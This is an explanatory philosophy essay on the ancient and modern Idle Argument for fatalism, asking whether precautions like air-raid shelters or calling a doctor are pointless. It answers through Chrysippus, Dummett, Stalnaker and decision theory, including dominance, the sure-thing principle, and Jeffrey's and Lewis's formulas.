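# Should an agent take safety precautions it expects to be futile?

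## The argument that precautions are pointless

The fatalist argument, which philosophers also call the Idle Argument or the Lazy Argument, is an old argument that nobody has any reason to guard against a harm. Either the harm will happen, in which case guarding against it will not help, or it will not happen, in which case there is nothing to guard against. The argument applies to precautions of every kind, where a precaution is something a person does, at some expense or inconvenience, to make a harm less likely or less severe. Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, but there is much less agreement about which step is mistaken. This disagreement matters in practice, because an account of the mistake also bears on what to do when there are real grounds for expecting a precaution to fail.

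The best-known modern version comes from London during the Second World War. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that the argument was very popular there during the bombing. When the siren sounds and you set off for the air-raid shelter, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you in this raid or no bomb is. If one is, any precautions you take will be ineffective, and if none is, they are superfluous, so there is no point in taking them. Londoners also applied this reasoning to single bombs, saying that no shelter would save you from a bomb that had your number on it and that you didn't need to worry about any other.

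Dummett's main question was whether anyone could sensibly try to affect the past. He imagines a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and who at once prays that his son was among them. An objector tells the father that if his son has drowned, the prayer cannot succeed, and if he has not, it is superfluous. This is the air-raid argument with the tenses changed. It can sound quite convincing, though Dummett took it for granted that nobody wants to accept the air-raid version. He also characterised fatalism very broadly, as the view that there is something absurd in doing any act in order that something else should happen later. On that definition, fatalism would make sowing a field or posting a letter as pointless as taking shelter.

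In antiquity the usual example was illness. Cicero gives it in *On Fate*, a work of 44 BCE that the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero explains that this was called the *argos logos*, Greek for "idle argument", because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all in life. He then shows that the argument can be restated without fate, by supposing instead that the statement "You will recover from that illness" has been true from all eternity, or false from all eternity. Rejecting fate is therefore not enough to avoid the argument. The second version assumes only that statements about the future are already true or false,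 which is very nearly the London fatalist's starting assumption.

Origen, in *Contra Celsum*, a Christian reply to the pagan critic Celsus from about 248 CE, gives the doctor argument in almost the same words and calls it a sophism. Celsus had complained that whatever Jesus predicted must come to pass, and Origen wanted to show that an event can be foreknown and still depend on what people do. He compares the doctor argument to a parody that has the same form but persuades nobody: if it is decreed that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman; if it is decreed that you will not, you will have none either way; so sleeping with a woman is pointless.

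People have kept making the argument ever since. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that it has never drawn as much critical attention as the philosopher Richard Taylor's 1962 argument for fatalism, but has lasted far longer.

### The argument in steps

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, took the air raid from Dummett and reduced it to eight lines. With small changes of wording they run:

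1. Either you will die in this raid or you will not.
2. Suppose that you will.
3. Then you will die even if you take precautions.
4. So any precautions you take will be ineffective.
5. Suppose instead that you will not die.
6. Then you will survive even if you take no precautions.
7. So precautions are unnecessary.
8. Either way, precautions are ineffective or unnecessary, and so pointless.

Line 1 looks beyond dispute. Dummett calls it a tautology, though he mentions philosophers who deny that ordinary two-valued logic applies to statements about an open future. Two short arguments follow, one supposing that you will die and the other that you will not, and line 8 combines their conclusions. Logicians call this pattern a constructive dilemma: A or B; C follows from A; D follows from B; therefore C or D. The pattern is about as safe as any in logic, and none of the earlier lines seems to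 take a large step. Stalnaker thought this was the real puzzle. In his view, one must explain why anyone took the invalid line to be valid, as well as identify it.

Line 8 conflates being ineffective with being unnecessary. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus ... a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, separates the two in the doctor version. "You will recover whether or not you call a doctor" amounts to saying that the doctor is not necessary, while "You will not recover whether or not you call a doctor" amounts to saying that the doctor is not sufficient. Ferreira reasons that the conclusion can mean at most that these two claims are not both true: if you call the doctor, you will recover, and if you do not call the doctor, you will not recover. This comes close to denying that the doctor makes a difference, where a precaution makes a difference if the outcome with it differs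 from the outcome there would have been without it.

Even if a precaution is pointless, it does not yet follow that you should not take it, and a more recent version of the argument closes this gap. In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin imagines that you are at supper when the air-raid sirens start, and has the fatalist argue directly about what you would be better off doing. If you are going to die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are than taking precautions. The same is true if you are not going to die. So whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying, and therefore you are better off staying. This version relies on the precaution being inconvenient. Whether you live or die is fixed within each case, so taking the precaution only adds a cut-short supper and a trudge outside, which makes staying slightly better in both.

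Believing in fate is different from accepting the idle argument, which makes a further claim about what follows for action. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), criticises a standard reference work for defining fatalism as the belief that deliberation and action are pointless. On the post's account, fatalism, unlike determinism, makes no reference to causes, and no fatalist believes in free will, though some determinists do. Chrysippus, the Stoic philosopher, believed that everything happens by fate but rejected the idle argument, because calling the doctor may be as much a part of your fate as recovering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the idle argument in its own section, apart from the arguments that start from truths about the future or from God's omniscience.

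### Some terms from logic and decision theory

A conditional is a sentence with an "if" in it, and there are two kinds. Suppose Anna has come home with a loaf. "If the baker was shut, she bought it somewhere else" is an indicative conditional. You judge it by supposing that the baker was shut while keeping what you know, including that she has a loaf. "If the baker had been shut, she would have come home without bread" is a counterfactual conditional, which is about what would have happened if things had been different. Both can be true if the baker was open and Anna was in too much of a hurry to go anywhere else. The fatalist's sixth line, that you will survive even if you take no precautions, is also a conditional, and much of the dispute is about how to understand it.

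An unconditional has the form "whether or not A, B", or lists other alternatives, as in Bledin's example "Whether Rodrigo or Brenda is making dinner, we're probably having pasta." Anyone who hears this will drop the first half and conclude that dinner is probably pasta. The fatalist makes the same kind of inference from "whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying" to "you are better off staying".

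Supposing something is different from believing it. A couple planning a picnic suppose that it will rain and work out that in that case they will eat in the car. They don't yet believe that they will eat in the car, and they go on packing the rug. The fatalist who says "suppose that you will" is likewise asking you only to suppose, since at the supper table you believe neither that you will die nor that you will survive.

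Decision theorists often set out a choice as a table, with a row for each act and a column for each state the world might be in. Each cell holds the result of one act in one state. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the acts are taking it and leaving it, and the obvious states are rain and no rain.

Dominance is the rule that if one act is better than another in every column of such a table, it is the better act. If one phone contract costs less both in a month of many calls and in a month of few, you can choose it without guessing which sort of month is coming. The rule can go badly wrong, even though it seems obvious. Charlow (2020), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, describes deciding in 2013 that he should quit smoking. He ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: smoking and not getting cancer, not smoking and not getting cancer, then, far below these,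 smoking and getting cancer, and finally quitting and getting cancer anyway. If the columns are "cancer" and "no cancer", smoking is better in both. Charlow nevertheless takes it as obvious that he was right to quit, because smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. The argument for smoking is the same as that of Bledin's fatalist, with cigarettes in place of supper and cancer in place of the bomb.

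Expected utility is the other common way of comparing acts. Each possible result gets a number for how good it is, its utility, and the value of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the results are. Bledin gives the formula, which in slightly different letters is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where *a* is the act, the sum runs over the states *s*, U(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given that you do *a*. Say that parking costs £3, the fine for not paying is £40, and an inspector comes round one day in ten. Counting pounds as utility, paying has a value of −3 and not paying has a value of −4 (a tenth of −40). So it is better to pay, although on nine days out of ten the ticket buys you nothing. In this case the inspector comes or stays away regardless of what you do. The formula also allows for cases like smoking,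 where the probabilities change with the act, and the bare dominance rule has no place for that information.

### What "futile" can mean

Someone who says "I expect going to the shelter to be futile" could mean any of four things.

A woman who says it is futile to go to the shelter during an air raid may mean, as a fatalist would, that whether she dies does not depend on what she does. She may mean that the shelter will probably fail, for example because it is a brick surface shelter and most of those that took a near hit in her district collapsed. In that case there is still a chance that hers will hold. She may mean that the shelter cannot work, for example because a burst main has flooded it to the ceiling. Or she may mean that she will not stay in the shelter, even if it is an excellent one, because the last three times she went down she could not stand the crowd and came up again after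 ten minutes, with the bombs still falling.

People use one word for all three claims, but each needs different support. She needs something like a record of how such shelters have done to show that the shelter will probably fail, knowledge of the water to show that it cannot work, and knowledge of herself to show that she will not stay in it. The last case is peculiar because she also seems able to decide whether to stay.

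The fatalist claims to derive futility from logic alone. His eight lines contain no facts about bombs, brickwork or the habits of the person he is talking to, and he would make the same argument about any harm and any precaution without investigating either. If he were right, the deepest tube station in London would be exactly as useless as the flooded cellar.

Someone can have evidence that an outcome does not depend on what they do. A doctor who says that a cold will clear up in a week with or without pills is relying on how colds behave, and might be wrong about this one. Dummett imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and spend two days coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the two days after the hunt. When the party returns, observers tell him how the men behaved, and from then on he sees no point in dancing.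 Dummett suggests that the chief may think the observers so likely to be telling the truth that more dancing would make no significant difference to the probability that the men were brave. The chief's reason for stopping is empirical, even though his beliefs about causes are odd. It depends on how far he trusts the observers, and would be much weaker if he found out that someone had bribed them.

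People who reject the fatalist's argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Some hold that it has a false premise, because the fact that you will survive does not imply that you would have survived without the shelter. Others hold that the fatalist sets up the decision table badly by using "killed" and "not killed" as its columns, since whether you are killed may depend on whether you take shelter. Stalnaker and Bledin accept every step before the conclusion but deny that the conclusion follows.

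## The view that the premises are false

Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE, could not answer the idle argument by denying fate, because he held that everything has a cause and that a given set of causes can have only one effect. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, traces Chrysippus's determinism to these two claims, which together imply that whatever happens was always going to happen. Chrysippus therefore accepted that you are either fated to recover from your illness or fated not to, but he rejected the step from "you are fated to recover" to "you will recover whether or not you call a doctor".

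### Events that are fated together

Cicero quotes Chrysippus's reply, which divides events into simple and complex ones. Socrates' death on a certain day is simple, because he will die then whatever he does. Oedipus's birth to Laius is complex, because it is fated only together with Laius sleeping with a woman, so nobody can say that Oedipus will be born whether or not Laius does so. Chrysippus called such events co-fated. In the same way, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover, in which case it is false that you will recover whether or not you call.

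In *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, Soto (2024) uses a more exact definition by Ricardo Salles. A future event is co-fated with a present one if it is fixed in advance both that the future event will happen and that it will happen because of the present one. For example, a student's graduation is co-fated with her studying if it is fixed in advance that she will graduate as a result of studying.

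Oedipus is a rather easy case, since in the ancient world no child could be born without intercourse, but plenty of people get better without a doctor. Hildebrandt concludes that Chrysippus must have meant something broader, namely that an outcome is fated together with whatever causes it needs in the particular case. Chrysippus's examples in a report by Diogenianus, a hostile Epicurean whom Ferreira translates, fit this reading better. In one, a cloak's survival is fated together with its owner's looking after it. In another, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd to expect him to fight with his hands down as a result, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself.

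Similarly, you may survive the air raid only because you go to the shelter. Line 6 of the argument, that you will survive even if you take no precautions, is then false. Line 3 can be false too. If you are going to die because you stay to finish your supper, it does not follow that you would die even in the shelter.

The example of Socrates is more awkward for Chrysippus, because he seems to allow that some deaths come on their day whatever anyone does. According to Ferreira, David Sedley suggests that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would have died on the same day in some other way, perhaps after being caught again or falling ill on the run. Susanne Bobzien objects that this gives the fatalist an excuse, since a sick man could always say that his death from this disease may be one of the simple ones. Ferreira proposes that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events. "Socrates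 will die on that day" is general enough to fit many histories, but "whatever he does" could not be added to a fuller account of how he dies.

On any of these readings, Chrysippus has shown only that an outcome's being fated does not imply that it will happen whether or not you call a doctor. For a particular illness, the outcome may still be the same either way.

### Whether the motive is fated too

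Diogenianus objected that what depends on us and what happens by fate are opposites, like sweet and bitter. If I can either guard my cloak or not, then its survival depends on me and is not fated. If my guarding it is also fated, then its survival does not depend on me.

Soto makes a modern version of the complaint. Chrysippus explains how a present act leads to a future result, but to answer the idle argument, he must also explain why someone who believes that everything is fixed should bother to act. His answer seems to be that the person's effort is fated too. Soto finds this circular because it assumes the motivation it should explain. Hildebrandt raises a similar worry about blame. A man who stays on his sofa while a child drowns might say that fate was working through him, and that he is no more responsible than someone a stranger has shoved into the road.

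Chrysippus argued that an act is up to you, and you are responsible for it, when it comes from your own nature and nobody forces it on you. If you push a stone cylinder at the top of a slope, you start it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, the sight of a chocolate cake (Hildebrandt's example) prompts you to eat it, but whether you do depends on your character. Critics ask whether your nature is itself up to you, and Soto finds no clear answer in the surviving texts. Hildebrandt replies on the Stoics' behalf that few people would accept "my parents taught me to love chocolate" as an excuse, but grants that philosophers still disagree about the general question.

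This dispute matters less for precautions than it seems to. A sick man can have a reason to send for the doctor whether or not he would deserve blame for staying in bed. He wants to recover and thinks his recovery may depend on the doctor, and this motive does not disappear when he learns that his desire to recover had causes. Marcelo Boeri and Ricardo Salles, whom Soto quotes, reach a similar conclusion. They doubt that Chrysippus will convince anyone who already thinks an act must be avoidable to be really ours, but they think he undermines the claim that effort makes no sense if fatalism is true.

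Hildebrandt reports a harder objection from Tad Brennan. The sick man does not know which of his possible acts is co-fated with recovery. Normally he would choose the act most likely to lead to recovery, but Brennan argues that if the outcome is already set, he cannot change its likelihood, so it is rational to be lazy. Brennan seems to confuse what is fixed with what the sick man knows. The top card of a shuffled pack is also fixed, but someone who has not seen it is still right to think it more likely to be a number than a king. The sick man can likewise compare how patients fare when they call a doctor and when they don't. If doctors cure some of their patients, they do so even if the world is determined.

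### Alexander's stronger version

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around 200 CE, used several forms of the idle argument against the Stoics. In one he says that deliberation gains us nothing if we must do the same thing anyway. In another he predicts that people who believe in fate will give up anything that takes hard work and choose easy pleasures. Chrysippus can answer both by pointing out that deliberation and hard work are among the causes of what happens.

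Hildebrandt thinks a third version does better, because in it Alexander does not claim that anything is futile. Alexander asks which mistake would be safer if we cannot tell whether everything is fated. If everything is fated and people wrongly believe that some things are up to them, they go wrong only in words, since they do what they were always going to do. But if some things are up to them and they wrongly believe that everything is fated, they may stop deliberating and making an effort, and so fail to do much that they ought to have done. It is therefore safer not to believe in fate.

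This argument can hold even if the Stoics are right, as long as there is a real risk that belief in fate will lead ordinary people to make less effort. Hildebrandt thinks that the unsettled questions about responsibility and about Brennan's objection give them respectable grounds for making less effort. But Alexander weighs only the dangers of the belief. A Stoic could answer that it also has benefits that outweigh them, such as the calm of someone who has learned to want only what actually happens.

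Alexander also makes the odd claim that a false belief in freedom does no harm if everything is fated. He reasons that people would act the same way whatever they believed, which is the idle argument applied to beliefs instead of to calling a doctor. Chrysippus could reply that a person's effort is co-fated with her belief that effort is up to her. Hildebrandt comes close to this point when he notes that belief in fate could make people lazy in a determined world too, and that they would be worse off for it. If so, believing in fate is risky whether or not everything is fated, and Alexander's warning is stronger than he made it. But the warning is still about what to believe. It gives nobody a reason to skip a precaution, and it depends on effort doing some good.

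### Dummett on the word "if"

Dummett goes through the argument line by line. His version does not mention fate, so he cannot answer it with a theory of how fate works.

Dummett accepts the opening line of the fatalist's argument. Some philosophers reject it because they think statements about an open future are not yet true or false, but they still have to explain what such statements mean. Dummett notes that they usually say a statement about the future becomes true or false when the time comes. The fatalist can then begin again with "Either the statement that you will die in this raid is going to become true, or it is going to become false", and the rest of the argument follows as before.

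Dummett thinks the only consistent way to avoid the fatalist's conclusion is to hold that the future tense never does more than describe how things are tending at present. People do sometimes use it only for that. When an English newspaper announces that a marriage "will not now take place", it implies that someone who said a month earlier that the couple were going to marry was right, even though they never did. But if someone bets that the couple will not marry on a particular date, only what happens on that date can settle the bet. Anyone who answers the fatalist this way would have to say that nobody can intelligibly talk about the future as the person betting does. Dummett expects most people to find that unacceptable, though he admits that it is not easy to refute.

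He therefore turns to the conditionals. The fatalist passes from "you will survive" to "if you take no precautions, you will survive", and from there to "your precautions will not be effective in saving you". Dummett accepts that there are ways of understanding "if" on which the first of these inferences is valid. The simplest is the one found in elementary logic, where a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. Here is how three conditionals come out on that reading, in each of the four ways the night could go:

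| What happens | If you shelter, you survive | If you stay, you die | If you stay, you survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| You shelter and survive | true | true | true |
| You shelter and die | false | true | true |
| You stay and survive | true | false | true |
| You stay and die | true | true | false |

In the top row, "if you stay, you die" and "if you stay, you survive" are both true. They are consistent, and together they imply only that you are not going to stay. Dummett says that for a precaution to be capable of being effective, it must be true that you will survive if you take it and die if you do not. Both conditions hold in the top row. So even if we grant the fatalist "if you stay, you survive", it does not show that the shelter was ineffective.

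A stronger "if", on which those two conditionals exclude each other, would not help the fatalist. "If you stay, you survive" would then show that the shelter was not what saved you, but it would no longer follow from the fact that you will survive, since the shelter may be what saves you. The fatalist therefore needs a weak "if" to reach his conditional and a strong one to use it. Dummett prefers to grant the weak reading and attack the later step, because it is notoriously difficult to say exactly what the stronger sense is.

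He allows that if you are going to die, any precautions you take will be ineffective, and calls this indisputable. This concedes less than it seems to, because it covers only cases in which you take precautions and die anyway. It leaves open whether a man who took no precautions and died at the supper table would have lived if he had gone to the shelter.

Dummett's definition of effectiveness has a weakness on the elementary reading of "if". The top row would be the same if the precaution were wearing a lucky tie, because anyone who wears the tie and survives makes both of the required conditionals true. The tie would therefore count as capable of being effective. To tell a shelter from a tie, one needs grounds for accepting the conditionals before knowing the outcome, such as a record of what happened to people who went to shelters and people who didn't. Dummett relies on such grounds elsewhere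 in the paper, so the weakness is probably not fatal. But his logical point only removes the fatalist's objection, and the case for the shelter has to come from experience.

### The prayer about the shipwreck

The example of the father who prays that his son was not on the list of the drowned is also relevant to this argument. Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous because it asks God to change the past, which is logically impossible. He thinks they misdescribe the prayer. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time of the wreck, not to undo a drowning that has happened. Since God knew then that the father was going to pray, He may already have granted the prayer. The case would be different if the father had heard the full list of survivors and did not suspect a mistake in it.

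The objection to the prayer has the same form as the air-raid argument, so Dummett looks for a refutation of the fatalist that has no equally good counterpart for the past, but he cannot find one. The father can say that even if his son is alive, it may be true that the son would not be alive if the prayer were never made. Dummett concedes that the same reply sounds sophistical when his dancing chief makes it, but insists that it cannot be sophistical if the answer to the fatalist was correct.

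Dummett does not need to show that prayers about the past work, so the odd result about prayer need not mean that his answer to the fatalist was too generous. The fatalist's argument against such prayers can be bad even if its conclusion is true. Someone who thinks that causes never come after their effects has a separate reason to reject the prayers, and it is no reason to stay out of a shelter. The parallel shows that if trying to affect the past is pointless, the fatalist's dilemma is not the reason. Dummett finds the difference between the two cases in what an agent can know independently of its own intentions.

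### Lower risk as a reason

Ayer (1963) observes in *Fatalism* that once you know the date of a battle, you cannot go on to ask for the date of its happening on that date. So if a bomb falls on a house on Tuesday, its falling on Tuesday is not a separate event that was already over on Monday. This may help someone who pictures the raid as settled in advance. A more practical reply to the fatalist is that a reasonable precaution makes death less likely, so it has a point even for someone who would have survived without it.

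This reply is compatible with the shelter making no difference to nearly everybody. In an invented example, a heavy raid would kill 20 out of 1,000 people if they all stayed at home and 5 if they all went to the shelter, and the shelter kills nobody who would have lived at home. The shelter then saves 15 people, while 5 would die and 980 would live either way, so the fatalist's description of it as ineffective or unnecessary is true for 985 of the 1,000. But nobody knows beforehand which group she is in, and by going to the shelter each person cuts her chance of being killed from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which most people would think worth interrupting their supper for.

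Chrysippus and Dummett deny that you can infer from someone's survival that she did not need the shelter. On the view considered here, even if that inference is valid, the fatalist is wrong to move from "unnecessary" to "pointless". A woman who leaves the shelter and finds her house untouched learns that the trip was unnecessary, but she did not know that when the siren sounded, and she had a good reason to go.

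### Why the argument persuades

In *Indicative Conditionals*, Stalnaker objects that Dummett shows that the argument fails without explaining why it persuades anyone. Dummett might reply that people hear a weak "if" in one line and a strong "if" in the next and do not notice the change. But it is doubtful that "if" has a weak sense for ordinary listeners. Most people who hear "if you stay, you'll die" and "if you stay, you'll survive" think the speakers disagree, and would be surprised to learn that both could be right so long as nobody stays. If that is how they understand "if", Dummett has not explained why they accept the step from "you will survive" to "you will survive even if you take no precautions", which is plainly invalid on their understanding.

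Djordjevic (2020) also traces the argument's persuasiveness to the word "if". English uses "if ... then" both for conditionals and for arguments from a supposition, and the grammar doesn't mark the difference. Djordjevic attributes the fatalist's argument and several other paradoxes to the tendency to confuse the two. Stalnaker's own explanation is that each of the two short arguments is reasonable under its supposition, but the conclusion drawn from them is not.

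## The view that the decision is described wrongly

Decision theorists have a reply to the fatalist that does not begin with the meaning of "if". They think he has set out the choice in the wrong table. In Bledin's version of the argument, he in effect uses "killed" and "not killed" as the columns. Bledin gives living a utility of +100 and dying a utility of −100, and takes off 1 for the effort of going to the shelter. With those numbers, the fatalist's table is:

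| | Killed | Not killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | −101 | +99 |
| Stay | −100 | +100 |

Staying is better by 1 in both columns, so it wins by dominance. The arithmetic is right and the columns cover every case, but the column you end up in depends partly on the row you choose. The fatalist compares outcomes only within each column, so he compares dying in the shelter with dying at the supper table, and living in the shelter with living at the supper table. People go to shelters because they might live there and die at the supper table, and he never compares those two outcomes.

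In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum takes from Weirich the example of a student who reasons in the same way about an exam. The student thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Titelbaum gives passing a utility of 20 without studying and 18 with it, and failing −3 without studying and −5 with it, so not studying is better by 2 in either case. Few students would be persuaded by this, because they know that studying affects whether they pass. People may miss the same point more easily in an air raid, since nothing they do on the ground changes where the bombs fall.

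### The sure-thing principle

Dominance is closely related to the sure-thing principle, which the American statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1954. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl 2016) retells the story Savage used to introduce it. A businessman is considering buying some property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was. He therefore buys without knowing who will win. The general principle is that if you would prefer one act to another knowing that some event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event had not, you should prefer it when you know nothing about the event. Savage wrote that he knew of no other extralogical principle governing decisions "that finds such ready acceptance". The fatalist's argument has the same form, with your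 death as the event.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a counterexample by changing the story slightly. In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democratic candidate's chances. Pearl adds that electing this candidate would be a disaster for the city whether or not the businessman buys. Buying may be a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one beforehand, because it makes the disaster more likely.

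The algebra behind this is short. Let B be the event, let p be its probability if you do f, and let q be its probability if you do g. Then:

EU(f) = p × U(f, B) + (1 − p) × U(f, not-B)

EU(g) = q × U(g, B) + (1 − q) × U(g, not-B)

Suppose that f is better than g whether or not B happens. If p and q are equal, both lines average their two utilities with the same weights, so f must have the higher expected utility. If p and q differ, f can be better in each case and still have the lower expected utility, because choosing f can make the worse case more probable.

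The sure-thing principle therefore needs act-independence, which means that the states do not depend on which act you choose. Pearl writes this condition as P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where "do(f)" means that you perform f, not that you learn you have performed it. Savage's own story met the condition, since nobody would expect one man's purchase to change the result of a presidential election, and his theory required acts and states to be independent. Jeffrey and Pearl disagree about whether this independence must be statistical or only causal, but in the air raid "killed" and "not killed" are not independent of the acts in either sense.

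Titelbaum's umbrella example meets the condition, because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Carrying one has a utility of 0 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, while leaving it at home has a utility of −10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, the expected utility is −0.7 for carrying it and −3 for leaving it. Someone who labelled the columns "I get wet" and "I don't get wet" instead of "rain" and "dry" could produce the fatalist's argument, since an umbrella is a nuisance to carry whether you get wet or not.

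### Bledin's three bombs

Bledin's table has three columns, for a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb. A large bomb will kill you whether you shelter or stay where you are, a small bomb will kill you only if you stay, and if there is no bomb you will live either way. He gives each column a probability of 1/3, regardless of which option you choose.

| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
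| Shelter | −101 | +99 | +99 |
| Stay | −100 | −100 | +100 |

Neither act dominates the other. Staying is better by 1 if there is a large bomb or none, but sheltering is better by 199 if there is a small one. The expected utilities are:

EU(shelter) = (−101 + 99 + 99) / 3 ≈ +32.3

EU(stay) = (−100 − 100 + 100) / 3 ≈ −33.3

Sheltering can be the better choice even if the chance of a small bomb is much lower than one in three. On Bledin's utilities, if the probability of a small bomb is p, the expected utility of sheltering exceeds that of staying by 200p − 1, so sheltering is better whenever p is above 1 in 200. In the milder raid imagined earlier, the shelter saves 15 people in 1,000, so sheltering is better by 2. If small bombs were impossible, staying really would dominate, and it would be sensible to stay.

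An act can be better for those who die and better for those who live, yet worse overall, which can still seem odd. Suppose 300 people face Bledin's bombs, with 100 under each column. If they all shelter, 100 die, with a utility of −101 each, and 200 live, with +99 each. If they all stay, 200 die, with −100 each, and 100 live, with +100 each. Staying therefore raises the average among the dead by 1 and the average among the living by 1, but lowers the average for all 300 from 32.3 to −33.3. The averages within the groups rise only because nobody has to walk to the shelter, while the overall average falls because 100 more people die.

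Pearl discusses a related effect, the Will Rogers phenomenon. It is named after a joke attributed to the comedian, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Something similar happens in medicine when better tests find illness in people whom doctors would previously have counted as healthy. These people tend to be less healthy than the rest of the healthy group but healthier than the patients they join, so the average lifespan rises in both groups even if nobody lives longer. Pearl attributes this to the change in the groups' sizes, which violates act-independence. The fatalist makes the same mistake when he makes separate comparisons among the dead and among the living.

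### Jeffrey's formula

Many decision theorists rule out tables like the fatalist's. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, requires the states in an adequate table to be independent of the acts. Savage needed this condition because his formula weights each result by the plain probability of the state, P(s), which is the same for every act. On the fatalist's table, the formula gives the wrong answer. If the probability of being killed is k in both rows, staying has an expected utility of 100 − 200k and sheltering has one of 99 − 200k, so staying has the higher expected utility by 1 whatever k is. It is also hard to see how you could settle on a value for k before deciding what to do.

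Jeffrey thought the condition too strict. People often think about their choices in terms of states that depend on their acts, and he worried that they might sometimes be unable to find any others. He therefore weighted each result by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, as in the formula that Bledin uses. This can be tried on the fatalist's own two columns. With Bledin's bombs, if you shelter, only the large one kills you, so your probability of being killed is 1/3. If you stay, the small one kills you too, and the probability is 2/3. So:

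EU(shelter) = 1/3 × (−101) + 2/3 × 99 ≈ +32.3

EU(stay) = 2/3 × (−100) + 1/3 × 100 ≈ −33.3

These are the same values as before. With Jeffrey's formula, the fatalist can keep his table, because the weights already account for how the columns depend on the act. But he can't choose an act just by comparing the entries in each column. When the states are independent of the acts, P(s | a) equals P(s), so Jeffrey's formula gives the same results as Savage's and dominance reasoning is reliable again.

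In Jeffrey's own example, the precaution is arming a nation with nuclear weapons, and the nation knows that its rival will make the same choice. In Titelbaum's version, war has a utility of −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is better by 50 in both war and peace, so it dominates. But a believer in deterrence may put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Jeffrey's formula then gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming.

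With these utilities, arming is the better choice only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 0.5, so the formula does not favour precautions as such. Someone who accepts all four utilities but thinks that arming would lower the probability of war only from 0.5 to 0.2 gets −20 for arming and 0 for disarming, and should prefer to disarm. People who agree about how bad each result would be could therefore disagree about whether to arm solely because they disagree about how well deterrence works.

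A fatalist might reply that you are equally likely to be killed whether you shelter or stay. If he is right, Jeffrey's formula gives staying an advantage of 1, as he claims. But on Bledin's utilities, he must then show that sheltering lowers your risk by less than half a percentage point. That is a strong claim about bombs and shelters, which he cannot establish by logic alone, and the evidence might go against him.

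### Columns that no act can change

The bombs make convenient columns because nothing you do at the supper table affects which of them falls. Some choices, such as whether to pay a protection racket, have no such convenient columns. Suppose a driver parks in a rough street, and a man offers to look after her car for £10, in a tone that clearly implies it will be damaged if she refuses. Repairs would cost £200. If the columns are "damaged" and "undamaged", refusing saves £10 in both, so by dominance she should keep her money. This is plainly bad advice if the man means his threat. But no independent event like a bomb can supply better columns, because any damage will be his response to what she does. How he is prepared to respond, however, does not depend on her choice. For instance, he may be prepared to break a window if she refuses and leave the car alone if she pays.

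The American philosopher David Lewis used columns of this kind for every decision in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His states are now known as dependency hypotheses, and each one specifies how the outcomes depend causally on the available acts. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes them as a "privileged partition", meaning a set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true, that the theory uses in preference to any other set. Lewis's formula is:

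U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a, K)

The sum is over the dependency hypotheses K, and V(a, K) is the value of doing *a* if K is true. The weights are unconditional probabilities, as in Savage's formula, so they are the same for every act. Using the same weights is safe because the driver can affect what happens to her car but not how its safety depends on whether she pays. Lewis allowed that there may be no definite fact about what an act would lead to. A dependency hypothesis might specify only a chance, such as a nine in ten chance of surviving if you use a certain shelter, and V(a, K) is then itself an average.

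If we leave such chances aside, there are four dependency hypotheses for the air raid:

| | Saved only by sheltering | Killed either way | Safe either way | Killed only by sheltering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | +99 | −101 | +99 | −101 |
| Stay | −100 | −100 | +100 | +100 |

The small bomb, the large bomb and the absence of a bomb correspond to the first three columns, in that order. Bledin has no column for "killed only by sheltering" because he assumes that the shelter never kills anyone who would have survived at home. In a real city, a bomb might hit the shelter and miss the house. His columns would then need to change too, because they depend on whether a bomb falls in your vicinity, and if the shelter is several streets away, your vicinity depends on where you go. In the four-column table, sheltering is better if the probability of being saved only by sheltering exceeds the probability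 of being killed only by sheltering by more than 1 in 200.

The table also shows what the fatalist has left out. He supports his first premise by saying that if you are going to be killed, you are going to be killed whether or not you take precautions, which is "killed either way". He supports his second by saying that if you are not going to be killed, you will survive even if you neglect them, which is "safe either way". He began with two alternatives that cover every case and has replaced them with two that do not. In the columns he considers, staying is indeed better by 1, and he would be right to rely on dominance if he knew that you were in one of them. But he has omitted "saved only by sheltering", the only column in which going to the shelter is better. (He has also omitted "killed only by sheltering", which would have helped him.)

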